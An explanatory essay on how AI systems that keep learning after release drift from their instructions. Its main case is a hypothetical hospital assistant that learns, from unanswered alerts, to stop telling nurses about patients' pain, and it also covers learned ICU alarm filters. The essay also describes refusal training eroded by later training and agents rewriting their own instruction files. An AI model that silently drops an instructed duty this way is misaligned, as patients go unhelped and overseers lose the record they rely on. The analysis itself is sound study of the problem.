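# Why learning AI systems drift from their original instructions: the nurse-alert example and its real counterparts

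## How a system can go on learning after it is put to use

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep changing after their makers release them. While in use, such a system records its actions and their results, and a training procedure uses the record to adjust it. Makers often want this, because a system that adapts can learn a user's habits and stop repeating its mistakes. But the same learning can also make the system drift from its instructions, wearing away behaviour that its makers put in on purpose. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni warned in *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) that learning systems may stray far from their programmers' guidelines, and in 2017 they gave the example of a care assistant that stops alerting nurses because nurses do not respond.

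### Four arrangements

Most AI systems today contain a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters or, in a neural network, weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these values step by step to improve the model's output. Systems differ in what happens to these values after release and in what else they store.

A locked system does not change between approved versions. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes locked medical systems as ones whose parameters the makers fix before clinical use. The same input gets the same answer in June as in January, or the same spread of answers if the model picks its output partly by chance.

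Periodic retraining replaces the model with a new version, fitted to data collected since the last one. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested every version on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they had kept out of training. While they added records from a single hospital, doubling the training pool from 8,134 to 16,268, the model caught between 72 and 75 per cent of sepsis cases. Later they deliberately corrupted a batch of 25,000 records, and the next version caught 43 per cent, so the checking software rejected it. Retraining passes on whatever the new data contain, but because it is a distinct step, somebody can test the new version before releasing it.

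Online learning removes that step, or shortens it to a few hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Normally, programmers use the same CodeBot for months, then its makers gather feedback and train, test and release a second version. With online learning, the weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so by month six the model is no longer the one the evaluators examined.

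Copies of an online learner can also come to differ from one another. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that if each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients and staff, identical data entered at two hospitals will probably produce different answers. They discuss a remedy, federated learning, which trains all the copies on data from every hospital while the records stay where they are. Many clinics could not afford the equipment this requires.

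The remaining arrangement keeps the weights fixed and lets the system accumulate text. It matters most for large language models, the models behind chatbots and many software agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a file editor). A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input. A long conversation is one such input, but its influence ends with the session. An external memory lasts longer because the system writes notes to a file or database, and software puts the relevant ones back into the context window in later sessions.

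Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe all of this with one expression in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. A system draws its output for an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* stands for everything the system carries over from its past: earlier turns, stored notes, and current weights. *z* stays fixed in a frozen system but changes with experience in the others, so the same question can get a different answer even though nobody has changed the weights.

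*Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper from The Memory Company, describes software that turned each episode of an agent's work into short written rules and retrieved them for later tasks. Success rates rose from trial to trial for two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, and stayed flat for the same models without the memory. The firm has an interest in that result. Its experimenters also gave each model the rules that the other had built up, which was possible because this kind of learning is stored in a file that people can copy, read and delete. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody can reliably do the same with a habit stored in a model's weights. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that safeguards in current models already weaken over long conversations.

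### Policy, reward, reinforcement and proxy signal

A music service that picks the next song is a learning system many people have used, and Hatherley and Sparrow remark that listeners already try to steer the ones they have. Suppose a very simple version. Its policy is the learned rule by which it chooses an action in each situation; here the situation is the listener and the hour, and the action is a song. Its reward, the number that training tries to increase, is 1 when the listener hears a song to the end and 0 when she skips it. Reinforcement makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that followed. The service can do this by keeping an estimate for each kind of song and correcting it after each play:

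new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The makers want listeners to discover unfamiliar artists, so they set the starting estimate at 0.6 for unfamiliar artists and 0.5 for familiar ones. The policy picks whichever kind has the higher estimate. When the listener skips a song by an unfamiliar artist, the estimate for unfamiliar artists falls to 0.54, and a second skip lowers it to 0.486. From then on the service plays familiar artists, contrary to what the makers intended.

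The skip is a proxy signal, an easily recorded substitute for what the makers want to know, which is whether she enjoys the music. She may have skipped a song because the phone rang, but the formula treats that skip the same as one made because she disliked the song. A song she dislikes may also play to the end because she has left the room.

The mistake will not correct itself either, because the service no longer plays unfamiliar artists and so receives no new reward that could raise the 0.486. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it later learns from. The standard remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking the action that the system currently rates as worse, to find out whether the rating is still right. Here the listener skips a few songs, but in other settings trying the worse-rated action can do much more harm.

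### Where an instruction can sit

Suppose the makers now require one song by an unfamiliar artist every hour. They could add fixed code around the learner, with a counter that inserts such a song every hour, whatever the policy has chosen. Learning does not alter the counter. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a companion essay by the Etzionis in Communications of the ACM, compares this type of safeguard to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the system it protects but quite reliable.

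Fixed code still has two weaknesses. First, it may depend on something learned. If a trained classifier decides which artists count as unfamiliar, the counter can keep firing every hour while the songs it inserts become steadily more familiar. Second, the code stays fixed only as long as the learner cannot change it. Pacchiardi and colleagues list methods by which systems change after release, and some of these rework the agent's architecture.

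The makers could also put the instruction in the reward, by adding a bonus of 0.2 whenever the service plays an unfamiliar artist. Learning doesn't change the bonus either, but the policy will follow the instruction only where doing so increases the reward. If listeners finish 60 per cent of familiar songs and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the policy drops unfamiliar artists. With a bonus of 0.4, the averages become 0.6 and 0.7, and the service plays only unfamiliar artists. Neither bonus produces the one unfamiliar artist an hour that the makers wanted.

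Developers of language models rely heavily on this route. They use examples and rewards to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and after training the instruction exists only as a pattern in the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that no barrier separates the weights that produce refusals from those that produce everything else, so further training on other matters can overwrite the weights that produce refusals. Neural networks are prone to losing old abilities suddenly during new training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that researchers first saw this in tiny models over 35 years ago and still see it in large ones. Training can also have unexpected side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more and more after training had rewarded a "Nerdy" style of conversation.

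The instruction can also be text that the model reads. If a language model picks the songs, its makers can put a sentence about unfamiliar artists in its standing prompt. An ordinary memory leaves that sentence unchanged but adds other text for the model to read. It may add fifty notes about skipped songs, and the output depends on all of the text together. An agent with permission to edit its own instruction file can rewrite the sentence. Retraining can change how a model responds to the sentence even if nobody has edited it.

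### Failures that resemble drift

A programming fault can look like disobedience. In their companion essay, the Etzionis give a simple example of a machine acting against its programmers' guidelines: automatic emergency brakes, which drew complaints from drivers about false alarms and sudden stops. But nothing in the complaints suggests that the brakes learned this behavior. If the fault lies in how engineers designed the detector, the brake will make needless stops from the day it leaves the factory, and correcting the design will fix it.

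A change in the world can make a locked model less accurate. Engineers call this drift too, even though the model itself has not changed. Covariate shift means that the incoming cases differ from those in the training data, and concept drift means that the relation between the facts of a case and its outcome has changed. Afdideh and colleagues built a detector for covariate shift and tested it on patients from two hospitals. With batches of 500, it recognised the other hospital's patients every time and raised no false alarms. Because such a detector checks only patient data, it cannot detect changes in the model. In one staged trial, the researchers let records from another hospital into the training pool. The detector read zero because the new patients looked normal, yet the retrained model caught 70 per cent of sepsis cases, down from 72 per cent for the original. A separate comparison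 with the original's score revealed the loss.

Some models are wrong from the start. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a system for predicting deaths from pneumonia that classed patients with asthma as low-risk because of a real but misleading correlation in its training data. The system learned this error before release, so it did not drift from correct behaviour. They worry that systems that go on learning can develop such errors after testing has ended.

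Comparing the current version with a saved copy of the released version on the same inputs helps to tell these cases apart. If the weights are fixed, the copy to use is the same model with an empty memory. If the copy follows the instruction and the current version does not, learning after release caused the difference. If both break the instruction, the cause is in the code or the original training. If the two are identical but results have worsened, the world has changed. These causes can combine, as when makers retrain a model on data from a world that has changed. An online learner may leave no saved copy, which is one reason the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists detailed logs of every update among the measures regulators might require.

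### What is usual now

Most medical AI on the market is locked. Afdideh and colleagues (October 2026) report that devices are generally locked once regulators have authorised them, and count more than 1,500 authorised in the United States by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number at about 1,450. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer care, also finds that most medical systems now in use are effectively locked. Regulation explains much of this. China does not allow a device to learn while it is in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests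 that gaps in European rules may push makers to freeze their models.

Makers of locked devices can still retrain them and release new versions, subject to review. These findings also apply only to products that count as medical devices. The Congressional Research Service notes that American law excludes from that category administrative software and some programs that give clinicians recommendations they can check for themselves, so a hospital may well run software that the device figures don't cover.

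Large language models usually have fixed weights and an external memory, and their developers occasionally release new versions. Praising a chatbot's answer does not change its weights, as Transformer explains, and when Claude seems to remember someone, it is drawing on a separate database. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that memory features are already widely used, while changing weights after release is still being researched. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, says that agents likewise keep what they learn on the job in text files, and that nightly updates to their weights are still only a hope. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers mostly treat learning after release, which it calls continual learning, as a problem of managing context. In September 2026, Beren Millidge,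 chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, still described continual learning as unsolved (Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

Training and use are beginning to overlap in a few systems. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, November 2026) covers a preprint about a model that edited its own weights and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions, and each session started again from the original weights. The newspaper found no independent replication. A commercial platform from the start-up Trajectory may matter sooner. Inc. Russia reports that the company, which has 18 employees, has raised 45 million dollars for the platform, which collects feedback from a customer's working applications and automatically retrains an openly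 available model on it. One client, Harvey, uses it to train models in contract analysis. The founders say that people keep control of the training.

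## The hospital assistant that stops alerting nurses

The nurse-alert example is a single sentence in *The Ethics of Robotic Caregivers*, a 2017 paper by Amitai and Oren Etzioni. The paper is about AI caregivers, programs that look after people and display emotion while doing so, with or without a robot body. The Etzionis imagine one instructed to alert a nurse when a patient complains of pain. Because it learns from experience, it may find that many patients complain often, that nurses do not respond, or both. It then concludes that "it is futile to alert the nurses" and stops alerting them.

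The case is hypothetical. The real failures the Etzionis cite involve a chatbot and a program that labelled photographs. Alongside the hospital assistant, they describe a childcare robot that somebody coaxes into giving away private information. In the hospital, nobody is trying to change the assistant, but it learns from patients' complaints and from how busy the nurses are.

The alert is important to the Etzionis' wider argument because they defend AI caregivers as partners of human staff and oppose using them as substitutes. The program reminds patients to take their medicine and chats with them when they are lonely, but it calls a person when something happens that it should not handle alone, such as a patient leaving the room. If it stops calling anyone, it has become the kind of substitute they oppose.

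### Two routes to the same silence

The Etzionis do not describe how the assistant learns, and it could stop alerting nurses in two ways. One is inference. The system predicts how likely an alert is to bring a nurse, and it has a rule to send only alerts that are likely enough to do so. Suppose its starting estimate is equivalent to having seen ten alerts, six of them answered, and it adds each new result to the tally. After 15 unanswered alerts in a row, the tally is 6 out of 25, or 24 per cent. If the rule requires a chance of at least 25 per cent, the alerts stop. A language model with an external memory could do much the same by writing itself a note that nurses on this ward ignore pain alerts.

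The system's prediction that no nurse will come may be quite accurate. It stops sending alerts because of its rule, under which an alert is only a way to fetch a nurse. But its instruction was to alert a nurse when a patient complained, regardless of what the nurse did next. A system that made the same prediction but didn't have the rule would keep sending alerts.

The system could also stop alerting through reinforcement, without predicting what nurses will do. It keeps an estimate of how much reward alerting brings, and each unanswered alert lowers that estimate. Once it falls below the estimate for staying silent, the system stops alerting. A system that learns this way could stop without forming anything like a conclusion, although the Etzionis' word "conclude" suggests inference.

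Engineers could tell the two apart by giving the system new information. If the staff roster shows that three more nurses start tonight, a system that predicts responses can raise its prediction at once. A system with only a learned value will stay silent, because only answered alerts can raise that value and it isn't sending any.

### The reinforcement route in numbers

Give an answered alert a reward of 0.75, an unanswered one −0.25, and silence 0. These figures make a nurse's visit worth 1 and charge every alert 0.25 for the interruption, whether or not anyone comes. If nurses answer a share *p* of alerts, the average reward for alerting is

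0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Alerting is therefore better than staying silent only if nurses answer more than 25 per cent of alerts. At a response rate of 60 per cent, the value of alerting is 0.35. Then the ward loses staff, the response rate falls to 10 per cent, and the value drops to −0.15.

The system does not know the new rate and has to learn it alert by alert. It uses the same formula as the music service, with a learning rate of 0.1, so each result moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. If the estimate starts at 0.35, its expected value after *n* more alerts is

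−0.15 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

The 0.5 is the distance between the old value and the new one, and every alert closes a tenth of the distance that remains.

| Alerts since the response rate fell | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.065 |
| 11 | 0.007 |
| 12 | −0.009 |

After 12 alerts, the expected estimate is below zero, and staying silent has the higher value. A ward full of patients in pain could produce 12 complaints in one night.

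Individual runs vary around this average. If the first nine alerts all go unanswered, the estimate drops below zero. At a 10 per cent response rate, the chance of this is 39 per cent. An answer when the estimate is close to zero raises it to about 0.075, which is enough for three more alerts if they all go unanswered.

Bad luck can also silence the system on a well-staffed ward. If nurses answer 60 per cent of alerts, the chance that any given nine alerts in a row all go unanswered is about 1 in 3,800. But an assistant that handles complaints for long enough will eventually have a run of unanswered alerts that takes its estimate below zero.

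Frequent complaints can lead the system to stop alerting nurses, even though every complaint could be genuine, because each one produces an alert and so another chance to learn that nobody comes. If the system keeps one estimate for the whole ward of whether anyone will come, a single patient who calls a dozen times without an answer can end the alerts for everybody. If it keeps a separate estimate for each patient, it will tend to stop first for those who complain most, who may be the ones in most pain.

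### Why the silence lasts

If the ward hires new nurses who would again answer 60 per cent of alerts, alerting is once more worth 0.35. But the assistant is in the same feedback loop as the music service. It sends no alerts, so its estimate of alerting's value stays at −0.009 however long the new nurses work there.

Exploration would let the system find out whether nurses would answer its alerts. If it sends an alert in 5 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise stay silent, each complaint has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 chance of leading to an answered alert. The wait for an answer then averages about 33 complaints, of which about 32 go unreported. One answer can be enough to restart the alerts, since it raises the estimate from −0.009 to 0.067. After a long staff shortage, though, failed exploratory alerts may have lowered the estimate to −0.15. The expected estimate would then rise above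 zero after four more alerts, which take an average of 80 complaints at one alert in every 20.

The makers would also have to restrict exploration to extra alerts. Otherwise, while alerting still has the higher estimated value, the system would explore by ignoring one complaint in 20.

Researchers who study organisations have known about this trap since 2001, when Denrell and March named it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains the name with a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never go near another one, even a cold one. Learners repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they discover when they have overrated an option, because they try it again, but not when they have underrated one. Denrell and March found that this biases learners against new or risky options in particular.

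A learner can come to underrate an option without giving it up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analysed learners who only try an option less after a bad start. In his example, the true average payoff is zero and everyone begins with two tries. Those whose first average is above zero make ten more tries, and the others make one more. A learner who starts with an average of +1 ends, on average, at one sixth, because ten new results dilute the first two. A learner who starts at −1 gets only one new result and ends, on average, at minus two thirds. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and about 59 per cent are below zero. So an assistant that cut its alerts after a bad week, without stopping them, would still tend to underrate them, although Denrell notes that the bias fades as results accumulate.

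Denrell also found this problem in Bayesian learners, who give each piece of evidence its correct weight. Their beliefs are right on average, but if they gather more evidence after a good start than after a bad one, most of them end up with a belief that is too low, at least when payoffs follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. A smaller number have beliefs that are too high by a wider margin, which keeps the average correct.

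The hospital case differs from the classic effect because the assistant's low estimate was correct during the shortage and became wrong when the nurses came back, whereas the cat is wrong about cold stoves from the start. People also find that kind of change hard to notice. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which participants saw only the results of their own choices. They picked the better option 44 per cent of the time when the option they had been passing over improved, and 67 per cent of the time when the change ran in the other direction. Showing participants the results of both options narrowed the gap to 52 against 64 per cent. Missing evidence therefore explains only part of people's slow adaptation, but it explains all of the assistant's, because nothing else in its formula could slow it down.

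However, people do not always hold on to a false impression formed from early results. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave participants two bags with identical contents and arranged the first 16 draws to make one bag look better. When good draws won money, the false impression did not last. When bad draws lost money, it persisted both in people's choices and in their estimates of what the bags contained. The assistant's formula treats gains and losses alike. If the makers add 0.25 to all three rewards and to the starting estimates, so that no result is negative, the assistant still stops alerting nurses after exactly the same alerts.

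Training can push a real system toward never exploring, as this example assumes. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to play a game in which it chose repeatedly among five options with uncertain payoffs. They tested it on 64 games of 300 rounds each. Before training, the model chose the best option at least once in the second half of every game. After training, there were three to six games, depending on the training method, in which it never chose the best option in the second half, even though it earned more on average than before.

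In one version, the researchers rewarded the model for copying a standard method that adds a bonus to each option's estimate. The bonus grows while an option goes untried, so every option eventually gets another chance. The model instead learned a bonus that depended only on how often it had tried the option, so the bonus stopped growing once the model stopped choosing that option. Six games out of 64 is a small count, and the payoffs in this game never changed, so we can't use the result to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital. But makers who train for high average reward should check whether their system still explores.

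### What the argument takes for granted

The silence depends on three premises, and removing any one of them changes the outcome.

The assistant will stop alerting only if alerts carry a penalty. If an answered alert earns 1 and an unanswered one earns 0, the estimated value of alerting can sink towards zero but not below it, even if no nurse ever comes, so the assistant keeps alerting. Makers have good reason to include a penalty, since needless alerts take nurses away from other patients. They can also add one by accident, for instance if the software counts every dismissed alert as an error. According to earlier research that Vanlooy and colleagues cite, traps of this kind can arise whenever exploring carries an implicit penalty. A bonus for each alert can be too small to help, as it was for the music service. A bonus of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 25 to 15 per cent, which is still too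 high if nurses answer only 10 per cent of alerts.

For the drift to occur, the system must also learn from the nurse's response. If clinicians instead reviewed a sample of complaints every week and marked the ones that called for treatment, the system could take its reward from those marks. A staff shortage would then not change the estimate, because it does not affect which patients needed treatment. The sample would have to include complaints that the assistant did not report, since an assistant that stopped alerting nurses would otherwise again receive no evidence about the complaints it left out. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists feedback about the action not taken among the factors that determine whether a hot stove effect occurs. The reviews would take up clinicians' time and delay rewards by up to a week.

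Finally, the assistant will learn to stop alerting nurses only if the duty to alert is part of what it learns. If fixed code sends an alert at every complaint of pain, the learned estimate can fall to −0.15 without affecting the alerts. The learning part can still choose the wording of the message. But this code, like the music service's counter, may depend on a trained classifier, and if that classifier learns from nurses' responses, it could come to recognise fewer complaints of pain. The Etzionis propose that separate programs, which they call AI Guardians, supervise the assistant.

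These premises explain why the alerts stop. For them to stop permanently, sending alerts must also be the system's only way to learn whether they work. If the system could detect from the roster or door sensors that nurses had returned to the ward, and if it used that information, it could resume alerts without waiting for an exploratory one that happened to work.

### Would rewarding patient outcomes cure it?

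One natural reply is that the makers chose the wrong reward. They wanted to relieve pain, so they should have based the reward on relief and not on the nurse's response.

But an alert relieves pain only if a nurse comes. Suppose that a visit relieves the pain in 80 per cent of cases and that relief is worth 1. The value of alerting is then 0.8*p* − 0.25, and the response rate above which alerting is worthwhile rises from 25 to about 31 per cent. At a response rate of 10 per cent the value is −0.17, slightly worse than before. Although relief is a better measure of what the system's makers want, using it makes the system stop alerting a little sooner.

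A defender of the objection could answer that outcomes vary in importance. Suppose every visit helps, one complaint in 100 is an emergency, and answering an emergency is worth 200, compared with 1 for any other complaint. At a 10 per cent response rate, the average value of alerting is then 0.1 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200) − 0.25, or about 0.05. Because this is positive, the assistant should keep alerting nurses even during the shortage.

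The system will probably still stop alerting nurses. Only one alert in 1,000 is both for an emergency and answered. Even if the system starts from the correct value for a well-staffed ward, now 1.54, its expected estimate falls below zero after about two dozen alerts unless one of them is an answered emergency, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. The reward is right on average, but the system stops before it has seen enough cases to learn the average. This fits Denrell's analysis, in which the bias grows with the variability of the payoffs. When he raised the standard deviation from 1 to 5, the average error grew from −0.141 to −0.705.

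One advantage of rewarding outcomes is that silence no longer earns a guaranteed 0. If a patient gets worse after the assistant ignored a complaint, the value of silence falls, and the assistant may start alerting again. But a patient has to get worse before the assistant learns this. The lesson is also unreliable, because a patient whose alert nobody answered gets worse too, which lowers the value of alerting. On a short-staffed ward where nine alerts in ten fail, bad outcomes would follow both actions, and the system would need many of them to learn which action was slightly better.

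### When fewer alerts are right

A harder objection is that the assistant may be right to send fewer alerts. If nurses answer one alert in ten because the other nine are about a pillow or a television, most alerts waste their time, and a system that learns to send fewer has improved. Denrell considers it sensible to cut back on an option that early trials have shown to be much worse than the others, even though doing so produces biased beliefs.

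Protection against the trap also has a drawback. Denrell and March note that learners who adapt more slowly, or less precisely, are more willing to try risky and new options, but also stay longer with options that really are poor. The ward shows both effects. With a learning rate of 0.01, the expected estimate takes 120 alerts to fall below zero, up from 12, so a brief shortage may pass before the alerts stop. In a lasting shortage, the assistant sends ten times as many alerts, most of which fail. If it does stop and its estimate settles at −0.15, it needs 36 exploratory alerts to recover, which take about 720 complaints at the 5 per cent rate.

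Whether silence is an improvement depends on why the nurses do not answer, which the response rate does not show. On one ward, they may know the patients well and judge correctly that most complaints can wait. On another, the only night nurse may be busy with a crisis, a situation the Etzionis mention. On a third, nurses may go straight to the bedside without pressing the button that records a response. The response rate can be 10 per cent on all three wards, and the assistant learns to stop alerting nurses on each, although there is a good case for this only on the first.

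The objection is most convincing for a system that distinguishes between complaints. Suppose it keeps separate estimates for mild and severe pain, and nurses answer 5 per cent of the mild complaints and 50 per cent of the severe ones. Alerting is then worth −0.20 for mild pain and 0.25 for severe pain, so the system stops reporting mild pain and continues to report severe pain, which is roughly what a sensible ward manager might want. But this works only while nurses' answers follow patients' needs. During a shortage, nurses can end up answering fewer than 25 per cent of the severe complaints, and the system then stops reporting those for the same reason.

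### Why the duty may hold when nobody answers

Under the rewards in the example, an alert is valuable only because it can lead to a nurse's visit. But alerts also have other uses, some of which matter most when no nurse comes.

An alert leaves a record even if no nurse responds. If nine alerts in ten go unanswered for a week, managers can see from the log that the ward has too few nurses or that the alerts are not getting through. Once the assistant stops sending alerts, the log looks like one from a ward where nobody is in pain. Managers lose the evidence of the problem that led the assistant to stop, and patients' relatives lose any proof that a complaint was made.

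Nurses also rely on the absence of alerts. If they know that the assistant reports every complaint, they can take a quiet screen to mean that nobody has complained and plan their rounds accordingly. Once the assistant has learned to stay silent, the screen stays quiet even when patients complain. Silence earns a reward of 0, as if it were harmless, but it misleads the nurses. The harm is greater for a patient who has told the assistant about the pain and believes that help is on the way.

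An unanswered alert may also be a reason to call someone else. A person who could not reach the nurse would probably try a supervisor. The assistant in the example can only alert the nurse or stay silent, so it cannot learn to do this. Its makers could add the option of calling a supervisor, but if the assistant learns the value of those calls from whether the supervisor responds, a busy supervisor could lead it to stop making them as well.

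The Etzionis want people and AI caregivers to divide the work according to what each does better, and they count listening to how patients say things among the human strengths. Under that division, deciding that a complaint of pain does not deserve a visit seems to be a job for a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing* (2021), a reply from nursing ethics, accepts the partnership but objects to dividing the work by relative competence alone, because efficiency may then overshadow caring as the centre of nursing. The silent assistant illustrates this worry, since it has become more efficient by its own measure while patients' complaints no longer reach anyone.

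A ward's staff may decide that they don't need an alert for every complaint, and instruct the assistant to hold reports of mild discomfort until the morning round. They would know what they had changed and could reverse it when circumstances on the ward were different. In the Etzionis' example, the assistant makes a similar but larger change without telling anyone.

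## Alarm filters that learn from what nurses do

Bedside monitors in intensive care have much the same job as the Etzionis' assistant. They sound an alarm whenever a reading, such as heart rate or blood oxygen, crosses a set limit. Alarms are so frequent that staff stop reacting to many of them, so researchers have built learned filters, programs that predict which alarms matter and silence or soften the rest. Some researchers label the training data by what staff did after each alarm, and count an alarm as unimportant if staff did nothing. The Etzionis' assistant made a similar inference.

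### How many alarms there are, and how many matter

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for serious heart-rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in six of the seven recorded leads, produced 45 per cent of the 12,671, so the share of false alarms for a typical patient may have been different.

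Even a correct alarm may not call for treatment. Drew and colleagues counted 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Guidelines advise against drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Only 12 of the 168 lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening. Finding actionable alarms, those that call for a clinical response, is therefore harder than weeding out false ones.

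*Not to Cry Wolf* (Schwab, Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports 13,938 alarms over 20 days of monitoring in a neurocritical care unit in Zurich. That is 697 per patient per day, or about one every two minutes. The researchers picked the days for which staff had labelled the most alarms, and these may have been noisier than usual.

More recent figures are no lower. For *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) collected about 13.5 million alarms from intensive care patients at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, between August 2019 and June 2021, although only one unit's logs were complete. Citing earlier research, they put the share of intensive care alarms that are actionable below 23 per cent. In *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit*, a Dutch master's thesis, Van de Ruit (2025) found that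 13 per cent of alarms were actionable for 26 children in Rotterdam. Both figures depend on what counts as actionable.

### What the noise does to nurses

Alarm fatigue is the loss of sensitivity to alarms that develops when staff hear too many that require no action. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the American press publicised in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Van de Ruit cites a report of 80 alarm-related deaths in the United States between 2009 and 2012.

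The best evidence on response times comes from a children's hospital, where Bonafide and colleagues found in 2015 that nurses exposed to many nonactionable alarms responded more slowly to later alarms. The strength of the effect is uncertain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established exactly how alarm load and alarm fatigue are related, and that there is no agreed way to measure the fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though days worked are only a rough guide to how many alarms a nurse hears.

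Alarm fatigue reverses the Etzionis' example, because the nurses, rather than the system, learn that answering is usually futile. A filter trained on the behaviour of tired nurses could learn the same habit, including their mistake of ignoring alarms that need a response.

### Building a filter

Developers start with stored recordings. For each alarm, they take the stretch of signal just before it, 40 seconds in the Zurich study and between 30 seconds and five minutes in van de Ruit's. They then label some or all of the alarms according to whether they matter. They train a model on these examples, using either the raw signals or summaries such as the median heart rate and the slope of the oxygen reading. The model then scores how likely a new alarm is to matter.

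Next, the developers choose a cut-off. A higher cut-off holds back more useless alarms but also more important ones. Finally, they decide what happens to alarms below the cut-off. Schwab and colleagues recommend a less pronounced sound rather than silence, because any filter will sometimes be wrong.

This last choice can matter a lot. Van de Ruit's hospital plans to move its young patients into single rooms and send alarms to handheld devices that nurses carry. As long as the connection works, the bedside monitor will stay silent and show only a visual signal. If a filter were placed between the monitor and the handheld device and held back an alarm, the only sign would be on a screen in a room that might have no nurse in it.

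### Who decides that an alarm mattered

Labels can come from experts who study the recordings. Drew and colleagues used four nurses with doctorates, who took a ten-week course in reading heart traces and followed a written protocol. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 per cent. In Zurich, the unit's clinical staff marked alarms that they believed came from a technical error or an artefact, such as a patient's movement disturbing the signal. Their labels were less reliable. A later review found 34 per cent of the 1,777 labels inconsistent, and these were corrected. In both studies, the labellers mainly judged whether the signal was real, which doesn't depend on how busy the ward is. But Drew's protocol also relied partly on what staff had written in patients' records. If an alarm for a stopped heart lasted over a minute and the patient's record mentioned no collapse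 or cardiac arrest, the reviewers could count it as false.

Expert labelling is expensive, and Schwab and colleagues think most hospitals could not afford an effort like theirs. The largest labelled collection that Klopfenstein and colleagues found in earlier research had 12,671 alarms, about a thousandth of the number in their own database. Staff reactions are an attractive alternative because hospitals already record many of them and a computer can do the labelling. The Berlin group's scripts processed more than 1,000 alarms a minute.

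INALO (Intelligent Alarm Optimizer for the Intensive Care Unit), a Charité project, takes this approach. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, by Mosch, Sümer and colleagues, describes its plan to pair alarms with the reactions to them and train a model to predict which alarms are actionable. Klopfenstein and colleagues, from the same institute, published detailed labelling rules. Under these rules, a low-oxygen alarm is actionable if staff stepped up the patient's breathing support within 30 minutes, or gave or increased a relevant drug within 15 minutes. For blood pressure and heart rate alarms, only medication changes count, including stopping or reducing a drug.

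These rules change the meaning of "actionable." The international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff would be *expected* to intervene in time to prevent or counteract deterioration. In the Berlin data, an alarm is actionable if staff *did* intervene, so an alarm for a patient who needs help and doesn't get it isn't counted as actionable, even though it meets the standard's definition.

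They can also differ when staff respond well. Examining the patient at the bedside doesn't count as an intervention, nor does putting a slipped sensor back. Turning a patient over doesn't count either, because staff often record it late or poorly. Timestamps also cause errors. Staff enter drugs through a form that often rounds the time down to the nearest five minutes, so a drug given at 10:04 in response to an alarm at 10:03 may be recorded at 10:00, before the alarm. Klopfenstein and colleagues found such rounding in nearly 60 per cent of entries and warn that ignoring it would make many actionable alarms look nonactionable. A nonactionable alarm can also look actionable if staff change a treatment for some other reason shortly afterwards.

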